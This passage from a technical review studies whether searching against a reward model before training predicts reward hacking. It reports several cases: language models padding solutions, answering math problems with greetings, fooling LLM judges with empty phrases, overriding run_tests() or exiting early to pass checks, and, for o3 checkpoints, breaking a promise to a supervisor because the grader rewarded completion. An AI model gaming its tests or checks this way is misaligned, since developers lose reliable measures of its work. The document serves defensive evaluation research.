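| InternLM2-7B | 0.573 | 62.1% | 1204 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.567 | 60.6% | 1189 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.566 | 62.4% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 0.547 | 56.6% | 1173 |

The rank correlation with the rating, computed from these figures, is 0.41 for the best-of-n score and 0.67 for agreement with human votes. The best-of-n score fails most clearly for InternLM2-20B, which came second in best-of-n, although the model trained with it was rated slightly below the starting model. A larger n doesn't help, since the correlation falls to 0.16 when only the results at n = 32 are used, averaged over the four language models that supplied the answers.

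Part of the reason is that the best-of-n score counts correct answers to questions in fields such as mathematics, science and programming, while the rating reflects what website users like. Agreement with human votes has an advantage here because those votes come from the same website as the final ratings. Frick and colleagues add that DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, so overoptimization may be less likely than with PPO. They expect the best-of-n results to be more informative for methods with a greater risk of it.

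Among these strong reward models, a higher score on the original RewardBench correlated with a lower rating after training. A reward model's results in its weakest categories of prompts predicted the rating better than its average did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one category. If so, developers should examine search winners separately for each type of prompt, because an average can hide a weak category.

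The benchmark also includes a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which, judging by its name and results, simply prefers longer answers. It agrees with 59.8% of the human votes, a higher rate than three of the nine reward models in the table, but with only 6% of the votes where people preferred the shorter answer. Best-of-n search with 32 answers per prompt is enough to reveal this preference, which the overall agreement rate hides, with no need to sort the votes by length. On answers from Llama-3-8B, the baseline's score falls from 0.448 at its best to 0.317 at n = 32, while Athene-RM-70B's falls only from 0.669 to 0.653.

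## Mathematical verifiers and language-model judges

In mathematics, a program can check a solution's final answer against the known one, which takes little compute and is fairly reliable. In one study that used this kind of check, a reward model that had chosen well among 1,024 solutions per problem ruined a training run within 25 steps. In another study, training collapsed because a language-model judge accepted answers with no content.

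### Grading solutions and grading steps

A solution-level reward model gives one score to a complete solution. Researchers often call it an outcome reward model, or a verifier if the score predicts whether the solution is correct. A step-level reward model, or process reward model, scores each step based on the problem and the steps before it. A step is usually a line or a paragraph.

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a dataset of 8,500 grade-school problems, and an early verifier for it. The researchers sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labeled a solution correct if its final answer was right, so a solution with two errors that canceled out counted as correct. The verifier predicted whether the solution was correct after every token (a word or part of one), which eventually worked better than a single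 prediction per solution.

When a verifier with 6 billion parameters chose from more solutions per problem, accuracy rose up to 400 solutions and then fell. Accuracy was measured against known answers, so a faulty gold model can't explain the decline. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that larger pools contain wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly, but they don't classify these solutions. They also didn't train a model against the verifier by reinforcement learning.

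Letting several top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer improved accuracy. The best number of voting solutions was three to five with 100 samples and about 30 with 3,200. A test of the reward model should leave voting out, because voting hides a single strange solution with a very high score.

Training a step-level reward model requires a label for each step. The PRM800K dataset supplies human labels for solutions written by GPT-4. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) instead estimated the labels by having the starting model continue each partial solution 16 times and taking the share of continuations that reached the right answer. The resulting score predicts whether the solution will end correctly.

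### Beam search reaches further than best-of-n

Best-of-n uses the reward only to choose among finished outputs. With a step-level reward, a search can also use it while the model is still writing. The beam search of Snell and colleagues works as follows, here with 16 candidates and four continuations each:

1. Sample 16 first steps.
2. Score them and keep the best four.
3. Sample four next steps from each, which gives 16 partial solutions.
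4. Repeat from the second step until the solutions end.

Best-of-16 can make a solution at most 16 times as common as it is in single draws. In beam search, each partial solution that survives a round gets four continuations, so every further round can multiply the expected number of copies by four. For N candidates, M continuations and a solution of T steps:

largest possible increase in a solution's probability = N · M^(T−1)

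For a ten-step solution, this is 16 · 4^9, or about 4.2 million, for roughly the same amount of generated text as 16 ordinary samples. If a sentence of empty filler has a 20% chance of appearing at each step, ten in a row will occur in about one solution in ten million. But a beam search with 16 candidates will sample about three filler sentences in every round and keep them if they score among the best four.

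Under the same formula, beam search has no advantage over best-of-n when the output has only one step, because the limit is N for both. (*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) likewise treats best-of-n as beam search with a single level.) Beam search finds exploits made of many fairly common steps, but it is no better than best-of-n at finding one rare step.

Snell and colleagues compared beam search with best-of-n on 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark, using a PaLM 2 model and up to 256 solutions per problem. Beam search did better with small budgets but often fell behind best-of-n with large ones. It stayed ahead on harder problems, but on easier ones its accuracy fell as the budget grew, while that of best-of-n did not. A plausible reason for the decline is that the model already solves most easy problems, so further selection mainly amplifies the reward model's errors.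 A developer who tests a reward model only on hard problems could miss this decline.

Lookahead search, which generates up to three more steps before scoring each candidate, generally performed worst for a given budget. Snell and colleagues attribute this to exploitation of the reward model, although the method also uses much of its budget on the extra steps.

The bad outputs either had only one or two steps or ended in repetitive steps that added nothing. In one example, the model converts between invented units, reaches the correct answer, and then announces several times that it has finished. The score was 0.92 when the answer appeared and stayed at about 0.9 through most of the repetition. That makes sense for a score that predicts a correct ending, because the right answer is already there. For the same reason, a check of final answers would have missed the problem.

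Best-of-n may have looked more robust than it was because the study used a weighted version, which adds up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer. An isolated exploit usually loses to a popular answer under this method.

### A reward model that passed the search and failed in training

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a step-level reward model on PRM800K and tested it before using it for reinforcement learning. The test included a best-of-1,024 search over solutions from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

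| How the answer was chosen | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| A single solution | 83.9 | 42.4 |
| Majority vote among 1,024 | 89.7 | 57.4 |
| Best of 1,024 under the step-level reward model | 91.6 | 62.6 |

The reward model also had the best average result on ProcessBench, a test of whether a model can find the first error in a solution. A developer would have had good reason to approve it.

They then used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 512 responses per training step. In the usual form of reinforcement learning, the value of a step is the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. Training collapsed at step 25, after about 12,800 responses. By step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was around 30%, compared with 39.5% for the starting model. The model had learned to write plans for solving a problem without carrying them out.

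The number of samples can't explain why the search gave no warning. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems, so at 1,024 solutions each, the search would have scored about 1.35 million solutions on that benchmark alone. A better explanation is that the search and the training combined the step scores differently. The search ranked each solution by approximately its lowest step score, while training added the scores up. Suppose a correct solution has five steps that score 0.9 each, and an empty plan has eight steps that score 0.6 each:

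| | Lowest score | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Empty plan | 0.6 | 4.8 |

The plan scores higher than the solution in training but lower in the search, even though both use the same reward model. Ranking the same pool by the sum of step scores would probably have put long plans or padded solutions at the top, but Cheng and colleagues do not report that search. The filler that Snell and colleagues found would raise a summed score even more, since each empty step scored at 0.9 would add 0.9 to the total.

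The proposed remedy, PURE, makes training use the lowest score too. It gives each step a weight that depends on its score r and a temperature T:

weight of step i = exp(−r_i/T) / Σ exp(−r_j/T), summed over all steps j

The method multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. With T = 0.1, the setting used in the paper, scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 give a total of 0.21, almost the same as the lowest score. With this method, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps, and the best version of the model averaged 49.3% on the five benchmarks. Training on known answers instead of the reward model gave 48.3%.

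The search still did not predict the failure that occurred during training. At step 270, after about 138,000 responses, the share of correct answers dropped sharply while the step-level reward rose. The model had started to answer problems with a thank-you, a birthday greeting or nothing. Cheng and colleagues saw reward hacking in every run that relied on the step-level reward alone.

They trace this exploit to the reward model's design. The model scores each step without information about whether more steps follow, and a polite remark contains no mathematical error. Ordinary samples from a mathematics model are almost never just a greeting, so a best-of-1,024 search is unlikely to include one. Beam search would not have helped either, because the exploit is a single step. Someone who thought to score a few greetings and blank answers by hand would have found the flaw in minutes.

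Another weakness of the search as a test is that its samples came from a DeepSeek model, not the Qwen models that the researchers later trained. The result may also depend on the pairing of reward model and sampler. Snell and colleagues had found that even best-of-n easily exploited a reward model trained on the same PRM800K data. They suspect this happened because the GPT-4 solutions in that dataset were too unlike those of their PaLM 2 model.

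### Repairs, and DeepSeek's decision to avoid the problem

Adding some known answers helped most. With the right answers for 800 of the 8,000 training problems and the step-level reward for all of them, the same Qwen model averaged 53.3% and training remained stable. But when Cheng and colleagues doubled the step-level rewards for another model, training collapsed at step 365, within only five updates. The model had begun to write very long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. Counting such solutions as wrong helped little, because the model learned to repeat itself in different words, which the repetition check could not detect.

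*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found similar problems when training with step-level rewards, including nonsensical text and unnecessary steps. Its remedies limit the reward a model can get from each step and from the whole solution. More broadly, *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) concludes that step-level rewards have helped more in choosing among samples than in reinforcement learning.

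DeepSeek chose not to use trained reward models for reasoning tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that both solution-level and step-level models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining them takes considerable compute and complicates the process. An account of the report in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) adds two objections to step-level rewards: it is hard to define a step in general reasoning, and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.

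DeepSeek instead rewarded correct final answers, code that passed test cases, and the required format. It trained R1-Zero, the first model in the report, for 10,400 steps with 512 outputs each, about 5.3 million in total. That is nearly 40 times as long as PURE's step-level reward lasted. For general chat, where no rule could check the answers, DeepSeek used reward models trained on preferences, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. It found that more steps with that reward could lead to reward hacking.

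### How far the degenerate outputs match

| Bad output | Under search | Under training |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated or unnecessary steps | Beam search (Snell and colleagues) | Step-level rewards (*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*; Cheng and colleagues) |
| Very short outputs | Solutions of one or two steps (Snell and colleagues) | Greetings and blank answers (Cheng and colleagues) |
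| Plans without solutions | Not reported | Summed rewards (Cheng and colleagues) |
| One enormous step | Not reported | An unsuitable baseline (Cheng and colleagues) |

Padding is the closest match between the flaws that appear in beam search and those that training exploits. A penalty added after the search would have targeted this flaw before training, but it would have to catch paraphrases as well as exact repetition.

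The short outputs match less closely. A birthday greeting and a solution that skips most of its steps both suggest that the reward model doesn't penalize missing work, and requiring a minimum number of steps might block both. But a developer who had seen only the abbreviated solutions would probably have looked for gaps in the mathematics.

Searching against the reward could not have revealed the enormous steps, because the training algorithm caused them. That version used the average reward per step as a baseline, which penalized solutions with more steps even when their total reward was the same. The model learned to leave out the blank lines that separate steps.

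The matches are only suggestive, because the search and training results come from different reward models and language models. None of these studies ran both beam search and reinforcement learning against the same step-level reward.

### Judges that accept answers without content

DeepSeek's rules work when a program can recognize the right answer, but many questions have answers that can be worded in several ways. Developers therefore often give a language-model judge the question, a reference answer and the model's response, and ask whether the response is correct. The reward is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no.

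Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered a weakness in this arrangement when one of their training runs collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, and the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of the trained model's outputs were the same two-word phrase, which might introduce a solution but had none after it. The judge accepted about 90% of the outputs as correct.

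They tested how common the weakness was by giving a range of judges ten responses without content, such as stock opening phrases and single punctuation marks, to questions from five benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning. In the table, the worst case is the highest acceptance rate for any one response on any one benchmark. The last column is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with human graders on ordinary responses. It is corrected for chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

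| Judge | Average false acceptance | Worst case | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 76.9% | 92.0% | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | – |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 0.70 |
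| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | – |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM-32B (repaired) | 0.8% | 5.4% | 0.87 |
| Master-RM-7B (repaired) | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Agreement with humans is a poor measure of this weakness. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, but accepted more than four times as many empty answers. Ordinary responses nearly always attempt the problem, so testing a judge on them rarely reveals whether it accepts empty answers.

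The rates behind these averages also vary widely between benchmarks. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7% of the empty answers on a set of questions from many subjects but 28% on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. For o1, the rate was 0.4% on AIME and 18% on GSM8K. These differences matter because an empty answer earns more reward in training only if the judge accepts it more often than the model's real attempts. With Claude 4 Sonnet as the judge, a model that solves 10% of AIME problems would earn more reward by giving empty answers on AIME, but less by doing so on easier questions.

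Among Qwen2.5 judges, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters combined few false acceptances with good agreement, while the larger 32- and 72-billion-parameter models were fooled more often. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response. Consistent with this, removing the question from the 72-billion-parameter judge's prompt cut its false acceptance rate on GSM8K from 88% to zero. On open-ended reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62% to 50%, and a judge often needs the question there to decide whether two answers are equivalent.

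Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five verdicts lowered the average rate from 67% to 51% for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge but raised it from 13% to 40% for the 7-billion-parameter one.

These judges date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not apply to the stronger models developers use now. But size alone did not protect the older judges, so a developer should measure the rate for a new judge rather than infer it from its general ability.

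### What the repair achieved

To fix this failure, Zhao and colleagues added examples of it to the judge's training data. They had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labeled these fragments incorrect. They then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the fragments and 160,000 existing examples. None of the ten test responses appeared among the fragments, so the low rates for the resulting Master-RMs reflect some generalization.

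However, much of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning. Multi-sub RM was fine-tuned from the same 7-billion-parameter model on the original 160,000 examples, without the fragments. This alone cut the average rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. Adding the fragments mattered more for the worst-case rate, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%.

The repaired judges kept their accuracy on standard tests. But a low acceptance rate for ten fixed responses doesn't show what a new training run would find. Zhao and colleagues also note that empty phrases, such as those that announce a final check, might work at the end of a response, but they leave this for future work.

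### Whether sampling would have found the empty answers

The paper doesn't report how often the starting model gave empty answers. The run sampled four responses to each of 30,000 questions, or at most 120,000 outputs. If empty answers had started at one in a million and nothing else had made them more common, the run would have had only an 11% chance of sampling one. They were probably more frequent than that, or training led to them gradually by making answers shorter and shorter. In either case, a search of similar size would probably have contained some empty or very short answers.

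That is also plausible because the phrases are normal ways to begin a solution, and these responses are unusual only in that they stop there. If 5% of responses open with such a phrase and one in a thousand of those ends immediately, one in 20,000 responses will consist of the phrase alone.

Best-of-n would have done little to expose these responses, because a yes-or-no judge gives every accepted response the same score. If the judge accepts 90% of empty answers and 45% of all responses, empty answers are only about twice as common among accepted responses as in the whole pool. Drawing more samples per question doesn't change that ratio, except on questions where the judge accepts nothing else. If one in 20,000 sampled responses were empty, someone who read 1,000 accepted responses would have only about a 10% chance of seeing an empty one.

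Sorting the accepted responses from shortest to longest would have worked much better. At that rate, a pool of 100,000 responses would contain about five empty answers. The judge would accept four or five of them, and they would be at the top of the list.

Zhao and colleagues also found new empty answers without sampling from the starting model. They searched 1.5 million words and short sentences, selected some of those closest in meaning to the phrases they already knew, and tried six on GPT-4o. GPT-4o's average acceptance rate ranged from 5% on AIME to 26% on GSM8K. This kind of search can find responses that the starting model would rarely produce, but it needs a known exploit to start from, and here the first one came from the failed training run.

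## Coding rewards: exploits that appear only during training

A reward that runs the model's code against tests gives no credit to the empty answers that fooled language-model judges, but it can be exploited in other ways. A program can pass without solving the task by returning memorized outputs for the tested inputs, ending the process before a check runs, or replacing the tests. The starting model may produce such exploits so rarely that a search barely detects them, but training can still make them the model's usual output.

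### From about 0% to 79%

The clearest example comes from *Steering RL Training* (2025), an AI Alignment Forum post that describes a coding environment with a deliberate flaw. Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, receives medium and hard problems from the programming site LeetCode. Each prompt includes the name of the function that will evaluate the solution, run_tests(), but not its code or any suggestion to change it. If the model's code defines its own run_tests(), that definition replaces the real tests, so a version that does nothing accepts any program. The researchers think people could easily make this mistake in a real environment by loading the tests before running the submitted code.

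An output counts as an exploit only if it passes its own run_tests() and fails the full set of real tests. GRPO training ran for 200 steps on 992 problems. Each step used 16 outputs for each of 16 problems, so a full run sampled 51,200 outputs. In every run, exploits outnumbered correct solutions after about 80 to 100 steps.

On held-out problems, the starting model exploited the flaw in about 0% of attempts and the trained model in about 79%. In another 14%, the trained model solved the problem but replaced the tests anyway. A model trained on the same problems without the flaw stayed at about 0%, so programming practice does not explain the increase. The trained model had learned more than a fixed phrase, since the evaluation used other names for the test function and the model's replacements varied: some returned immediately, some printed results without checking them, and some checked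 only the examples from the problem statement.

### How many samples a search would have needed

Before training, the model exploited the flaw, or tried to, in 0.09% of its outputs. This may be a single output, because the researchers evaluated models with 10 samples on each of 113 test problems, and one output in 1,130 is 0.09%. If so, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.002% to 0.5%.

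The detection formula gives the number of outputs to sample for a 95% chance of getting at least one exploit, assuming that outputs are independent and that the exploit rate is the same for every problem.

| Assumed rate of exploits | Outputs needed | Share of the 51,200 in a training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 3,300 | 6% |
| 0.009% | 33,000 | 65% |
| 0.002% | 150,000 | 290% |

The first row is optimistic because the 0.09% includes attempts that failed and correct solutions that also replaced the tests. The second row assumes that one attempt in ten is a working exploit. The third row's rate is less likely, since it would give a run only a 40% chance of sampling an exploit in its first 100 steps, and every run had learned the exploit by then. A search of a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of outputs would therefore probably have contained one. A search of that size is practical,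 since 32 samples for each of the 992 problems would come to about 32,000.

The developer would also have to notice the exploit. The reward gives a working exploit and a correct solution the same score, and the starting model solved the training problems in about 20% of attempts. Even if 0.09% of all outputs were exploits, they would make up less than 0.5% of the outputs with full reward, and someone who read 200 of these at random would have a 59% chance of seeing one. Starting with the problems on which nearly every sample fails would help. If the model can't solve a problem, any output that earns full reward is an exploit, and best-of-n will select it. GRPO also reinforces rare passing outputs most strongly. A single passing output in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 3.9, compared with 1 when half the group passes.

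Running the real tests in a separate process would flag every exploit without anyone having to read the solutions. But a developer who had thought of that would probably have designed the reward that way.

This case is also harder for search than a typical one, because the researchers wanted a flaw that the starting model almost never exploited. They tried two other versions in which the prompt included some of the tests and the model had to return them with its solution. The starting model already tampered with those tests at a measurable rate, so a search would have found those flaws more easily. Training made the tampering common in these versions too, though the researchers ran each one only once.

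### The starting rate does not determine the onset

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied the same flaw with a much larger search. Before training, they drew 1,024 outputs for each of the 992 problems, about a million in total and 20 times as many as in the training run described above. They then recorded 325 training runs of two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, on this flaw and one other. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half the outputs are exploits.

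A higher starting rate did not always mean an earlier onset. Even with the same starting model, the onset changed with the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of outputs per problem, and it varied between runs with identical settings. More outputs per problem could bring the onset forward, partly because the onset is counted in steps and each step then contains up to four times as many outputs. Putting easy problems first also led to an earlier onset than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order groups the hard problems late in training, when correct solutions to them are too rare to compete with the exploit.

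The other flawed reward in their study shows that the most common error in a search is not always the one that training amplifies. The prompt showed a few example tests, and the reward accepted any code that passed them. Among the search outputs that passed only the examples, ordinary wrong programs were fairly common and obvious hard-coding of the expected answers was much rarer. But hard-coding came to dominate training, so ranking the problems by their frequency in the search would have put them in the wrong order.

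Deng and colleagues could predict the onset quite well once they added some data from training runs. Their simulator, SimHack, combines the starting rates for each problem with data from 10 runs of the smaller model. For eight sets of training settings on the larger model, its prediction of the median onset was off by 11% on average, compared with 24% for an estimate from five actual runs with the target settings. Both averages include one set of settings with zero error, probably because no run reached the onset. The method works only for exploits that are already known, because the simulator tracks outputs labeled as exploits.

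In *Which Loopholes Get Found*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) multiplied each exploit's starting rate by the judge's false acceptance rate. In all 12 main runs where any exploit took hold, the one with the highest product did so first. They had to plant the exploits through fine-tuning because only 19 of 174,760 natural outputs contained one.

### Telling the model to look for exploits

Because rare exploits take many samples to find, a developer might instead instruct the model to look for them. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* suggests that this can produce exploits that ordinary training rarely reaches.

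EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed checker, and a secure checker shows whether the code really works. Some exploits are trivial, such as adding a particular comment to the code. Others require the submitted program to alter the inputs that the checker uses to compute the expected answers. Every problem includes a hint written to look like part of a specification, a log or an error message. The model could in principle work out the flaw from this hint.

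The researchers then trained Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. They varied the settings and the mix of exploits, and let some models retry after feedback. The models learned to exploit the checkers very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt explicitly told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the flawed and secure checkers' rewards grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself, and much of that gap came from genuine but buggy solutions that passed weak tests.

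A model that is able to exploit a checker may rarely do so unless told to. EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 others. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, both found about 35% of the new ones. Without the instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in less than 5%. A search that included the instruction would have made the two models look equally risky.

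It is harder to explain why these Qwen models learned exploits so slowly when Qwen3-4B learned to replace run_tests() within 100 steps. Qwen3-4B may have learned faster because a single flaw worked on every LeetCode problem, so each reinforced exploit strengthened the same behavior, while EleutherAI divided its problems among many flaws. That would fit the prediction that training favors strategies that work across many prompts. But the prompts, model sizes and training settings also differed, and nobody has tested this explanation.

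### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare output without waiting for it to appear. The search makes the model begin its output in an unusual way that often leads to the exploit, then corrects the estimate for how unlikely that beginning was.

Suppose a model begins its reasoning with "I could skip the tests" once in 100,000 answers, and half of those answers end in an exploit. This opening therefore leads to an exploit once in 200,000 answers, and a developer would have to sample about 600,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing one. The developer can instead write the opening into the model's reasoning 100 times and let the model continue. About 50 of those answers will contain the exploit. Multiplying that 50% by the opening's natural probability of one in 100,000 gives the same rate of one in 200,000 from only 100 answers.

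When there are many possible openings, each attempt needs its own correction:

estimated rate = average of E · p(opening)/q(opening) over all attempts

E is 1 if the attempt ends in an exploit and 0 otherwise. On its own, the model produces the opening with probability p, while the search chooses it with probability q. In the example, p is one in 100,000 and q is 1.

The method fails if most exploits begin in some other way. Suppose the same model also produces an exploit by accident in one of every 1,000 answers that begin normally. The true rate is then about one in 1,000, but the search still estimates one in 200,000 because it never tries a normal opening. The estimate is correct on average if q gives every possible opening a nonzero probability, but it will nearly always be too low if the search rarely tries the openings that lead to most exploits.

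EleutherAI later used this method on GPT-OSS 20B while fine-tuning it on examples of exploits. The researchers wanted openings that resembled the model's own reasoning, so they fine-tuned a second copy on exploits without any reasoning, let that copy reason before it answered, and used the first words of its reasoning as openings for the model under study. They also drew 64 ordinary answers to each problem to measure the true exploit rates early in training.

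| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 330 million | 1 in 3,400 |
| 6 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 330 |
| 15 | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 220 |
| 25 | 1 in 3,200 | 1 in 90 |
| 44 | 1 in 83 | 1 in 15 |

The importance-sampling estimates at the first three checkpoints were too low by a factor of roughly 100 to 100,000. At the first checkpoint, ordinary sampling found two exploits in about 10,000 attempts, while the estimate implied that even a million attempts would probably contain none. Later estimates came close to the measured rates, but by then ordinary sampling could find exploits easily. At the last three checkpoints the estimates exceeded 100%, which is impossible for a probability and shows how noisy the corrections are.

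EleutherAI's explanation is consistent with the accidental exploits in the example. At checkpoint 15, 35 of the 56 exploits came from reasoning that contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass". The model had reasoned normally and ended up with code that exploited the checker. By checkpoint 44, only 17% of exploits arose this way. The openings represented deliberate exploitation, which became the usual source of exploits only later.

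The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. EleutherAI used the first few checkpoints to try to predict which exploit types would eventually appear in more than 10% of answers. The slope of the estimates perfectly separated the six types that did from the ten cases that did not. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the openings, the prediction was no better than chance, so it seems to matter that the openings resemble the model's own reasoning.

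EleutherAI warns that this task was unrealistically easy. The model learned from examples of exploits, not through reinforcement learning. Eight of the ten negative cases came from a control model trained on ordinary data and only two from the model trained on exploits, so the method mostly had to tell the two models apart. In a real run, a model may also find exploits that nobody is tracking. A trend requires several checkpoints, so it can give a warning only after training has begun. A developer with only the starting model would have had just the first estimate, which was about 100,000 times too low.

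### Choosing an agent's actions turn by turn

Coding models increasingly work as agents that run commands and read the results over many turns. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) applies best-of-n to each turn. One model proposes four or eight actions, a second model selects one, and the agent executes only that action. The paper tests this on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with two agents, two selectors and four attempts at each task. The share of attempts that passed rose from 73% to about 77% for the stronger agent, and from 48% to between 53% and 55% for the weaker one.

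To check whether the gains came from exploits, they had another language model examine all 2,300 passing attempts, with access to the tests and the reference solutions. It judged 17 to be exploits:

| | Passing attempts | Judged to be exploits | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without search | 430 | 4 | 0.9% |
| With turn-level best-of-n | 1,870 | 13 | 0.7% |

The exploits included ending a program early to avoid a memory check and restoring the corrected version of a file from its stored history. Search did not raise the observed rate of exploits, but there were too few cases to rule out a doubling. The model that examined the attempts was a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which was also one of the two selectors, so it was not fully independent.

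Even a precise result would show little about training, because the search did not optimize the reward that training would use. The selector chose the action that seemed most likely to make genuine progress, before any action was executed and without ever seeing the test results. Choosing among eight actions on each of about 34 turns is strong selection, but it favors actions that look like progress, whereas reinforcement learning would reinforce whatever passed the tests. If an agent can't solve a task honestly but occasionally exploits the checker, best-of-n over complete attempts, ranked by test result, would return an exploit whenever the pool contained one. A selector that judges progress might well reject that exploit.

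In one case, the selector did favor a shortcut. On an ambiguous task, it chose to visit the benchmark's public code repository because the expected answer was probably defined there. Over the following turns, it kept choosing actions that led the agent to download the repository and read the solution.

The attempts without search are more informative for a developer who plans to train on these tasks. The agent used an exploit in four of 712 attempts (about 0.6%), several times the rate at which Qwen3-4B first tried to replace its tests. In two of the four, the agent was supposed to repair the OCaml compiler but downloaded the project's published source code and copied the fix. A test-based reward would have reinforced all four exploits.

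### Later checkpoints side more with the grader

Searches run before training sample from the starting model, but the tendency to aim at the reward may grow during training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. If the first copy favors finishing the task over honesty more than the second does, the model is following the grader over its developer.

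In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then received a coding task that it could complete only with that tool.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Tests of coding style, such as whether the model writes loops the way the grader prefers, also trended upward on average over 14 evaluations, although the strength of the trend varied. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents put two other authorities in conflict, such as users and developers, so the growing tendency was mostly specific to the grader.

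This gives developers a reason to search with more than the starting model. A model whose behavior depends little on how it is graded may ignore a mention of run_tests(), while a later checkpoint may exploit it. Sampling from later checkpoints of the same run, or from a similar model that has already been through reinforcement learning, could reveal exploits that the starting model almost never produces. Højmark and colleagues did not test this directly, since they measured whose preferences the model followed and did not count new exploits. But their summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), recommends auditing checkpoints during training instead of waiting until deployment.

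## How to run the test on a new reward model

A developer needs a pool of outputs from the starting model, a referee, and a few short programs that count features of the text. Most of the computing time goes to sampling and scoring, while people spend most of their time reading the winning outputs.

### Building the pool

The prompts should come from the training set, in the same mix and with the same template, sampling temperature and length limit as in training, because many exploits work on only some kinds of prompt. The outputs should come from the exact model the developer intends to train. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove that the choice of model can matter by constructing four starting models for which the same repaired reward model gives identical results on any fixed test set, yet the repair improves the trained model for only two of them.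 They recommend testing a repair on at least two starting models of different lineages. That makes sense for someone who publishes a reward model, but a developer with a single model to train can use the whole testing budget on that one.

The search should rank solutions by the same score that training will use, including any rescaling or summing. Cheng and colleagues' step-level reward model passed the test when the search ranked solutions by roughly their lowest step score, but then failed in training that summed the step scores.

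A fixed budget can go toward more samples per prompt, which reach rarer outputs, or toward more prompts, which catch exploits that work on only a few prompts. A tester can draw about a thousand samples for each of several hundred prompts (a deep pool), then add a single sample for each of many thousands of prompts (a wide pool). At 400 tokens per output, a wide pool of 20,000 samples takes 8 million tokens, about 4% of the total for a deep pool with 500 prompts and 1,024 samples each. A program can sort the wide pool by length or language and pick out the odd cases that score well, so nobody has to read through it.

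### Results for every n from one pool

*WebGPT* (2021), a paper on a question-answering model that browses the web, describes a way to measure best-of-n by averaging the result over every possible group of n outputs from a pool of N. Gao and colleagues used this method for their best-of-n curves. It is better than repeatedly drawing 16 outputs and keeping the winner, which uses up 16 outputs for each measurement of best-of-16 and requires new outputs for every other n.

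Sort the N outputs to one prompt from the lowest reward to the highest. Output i wins a group if the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 outputs below it. With C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, and v_i for whatever the developer wants to measure in output i:

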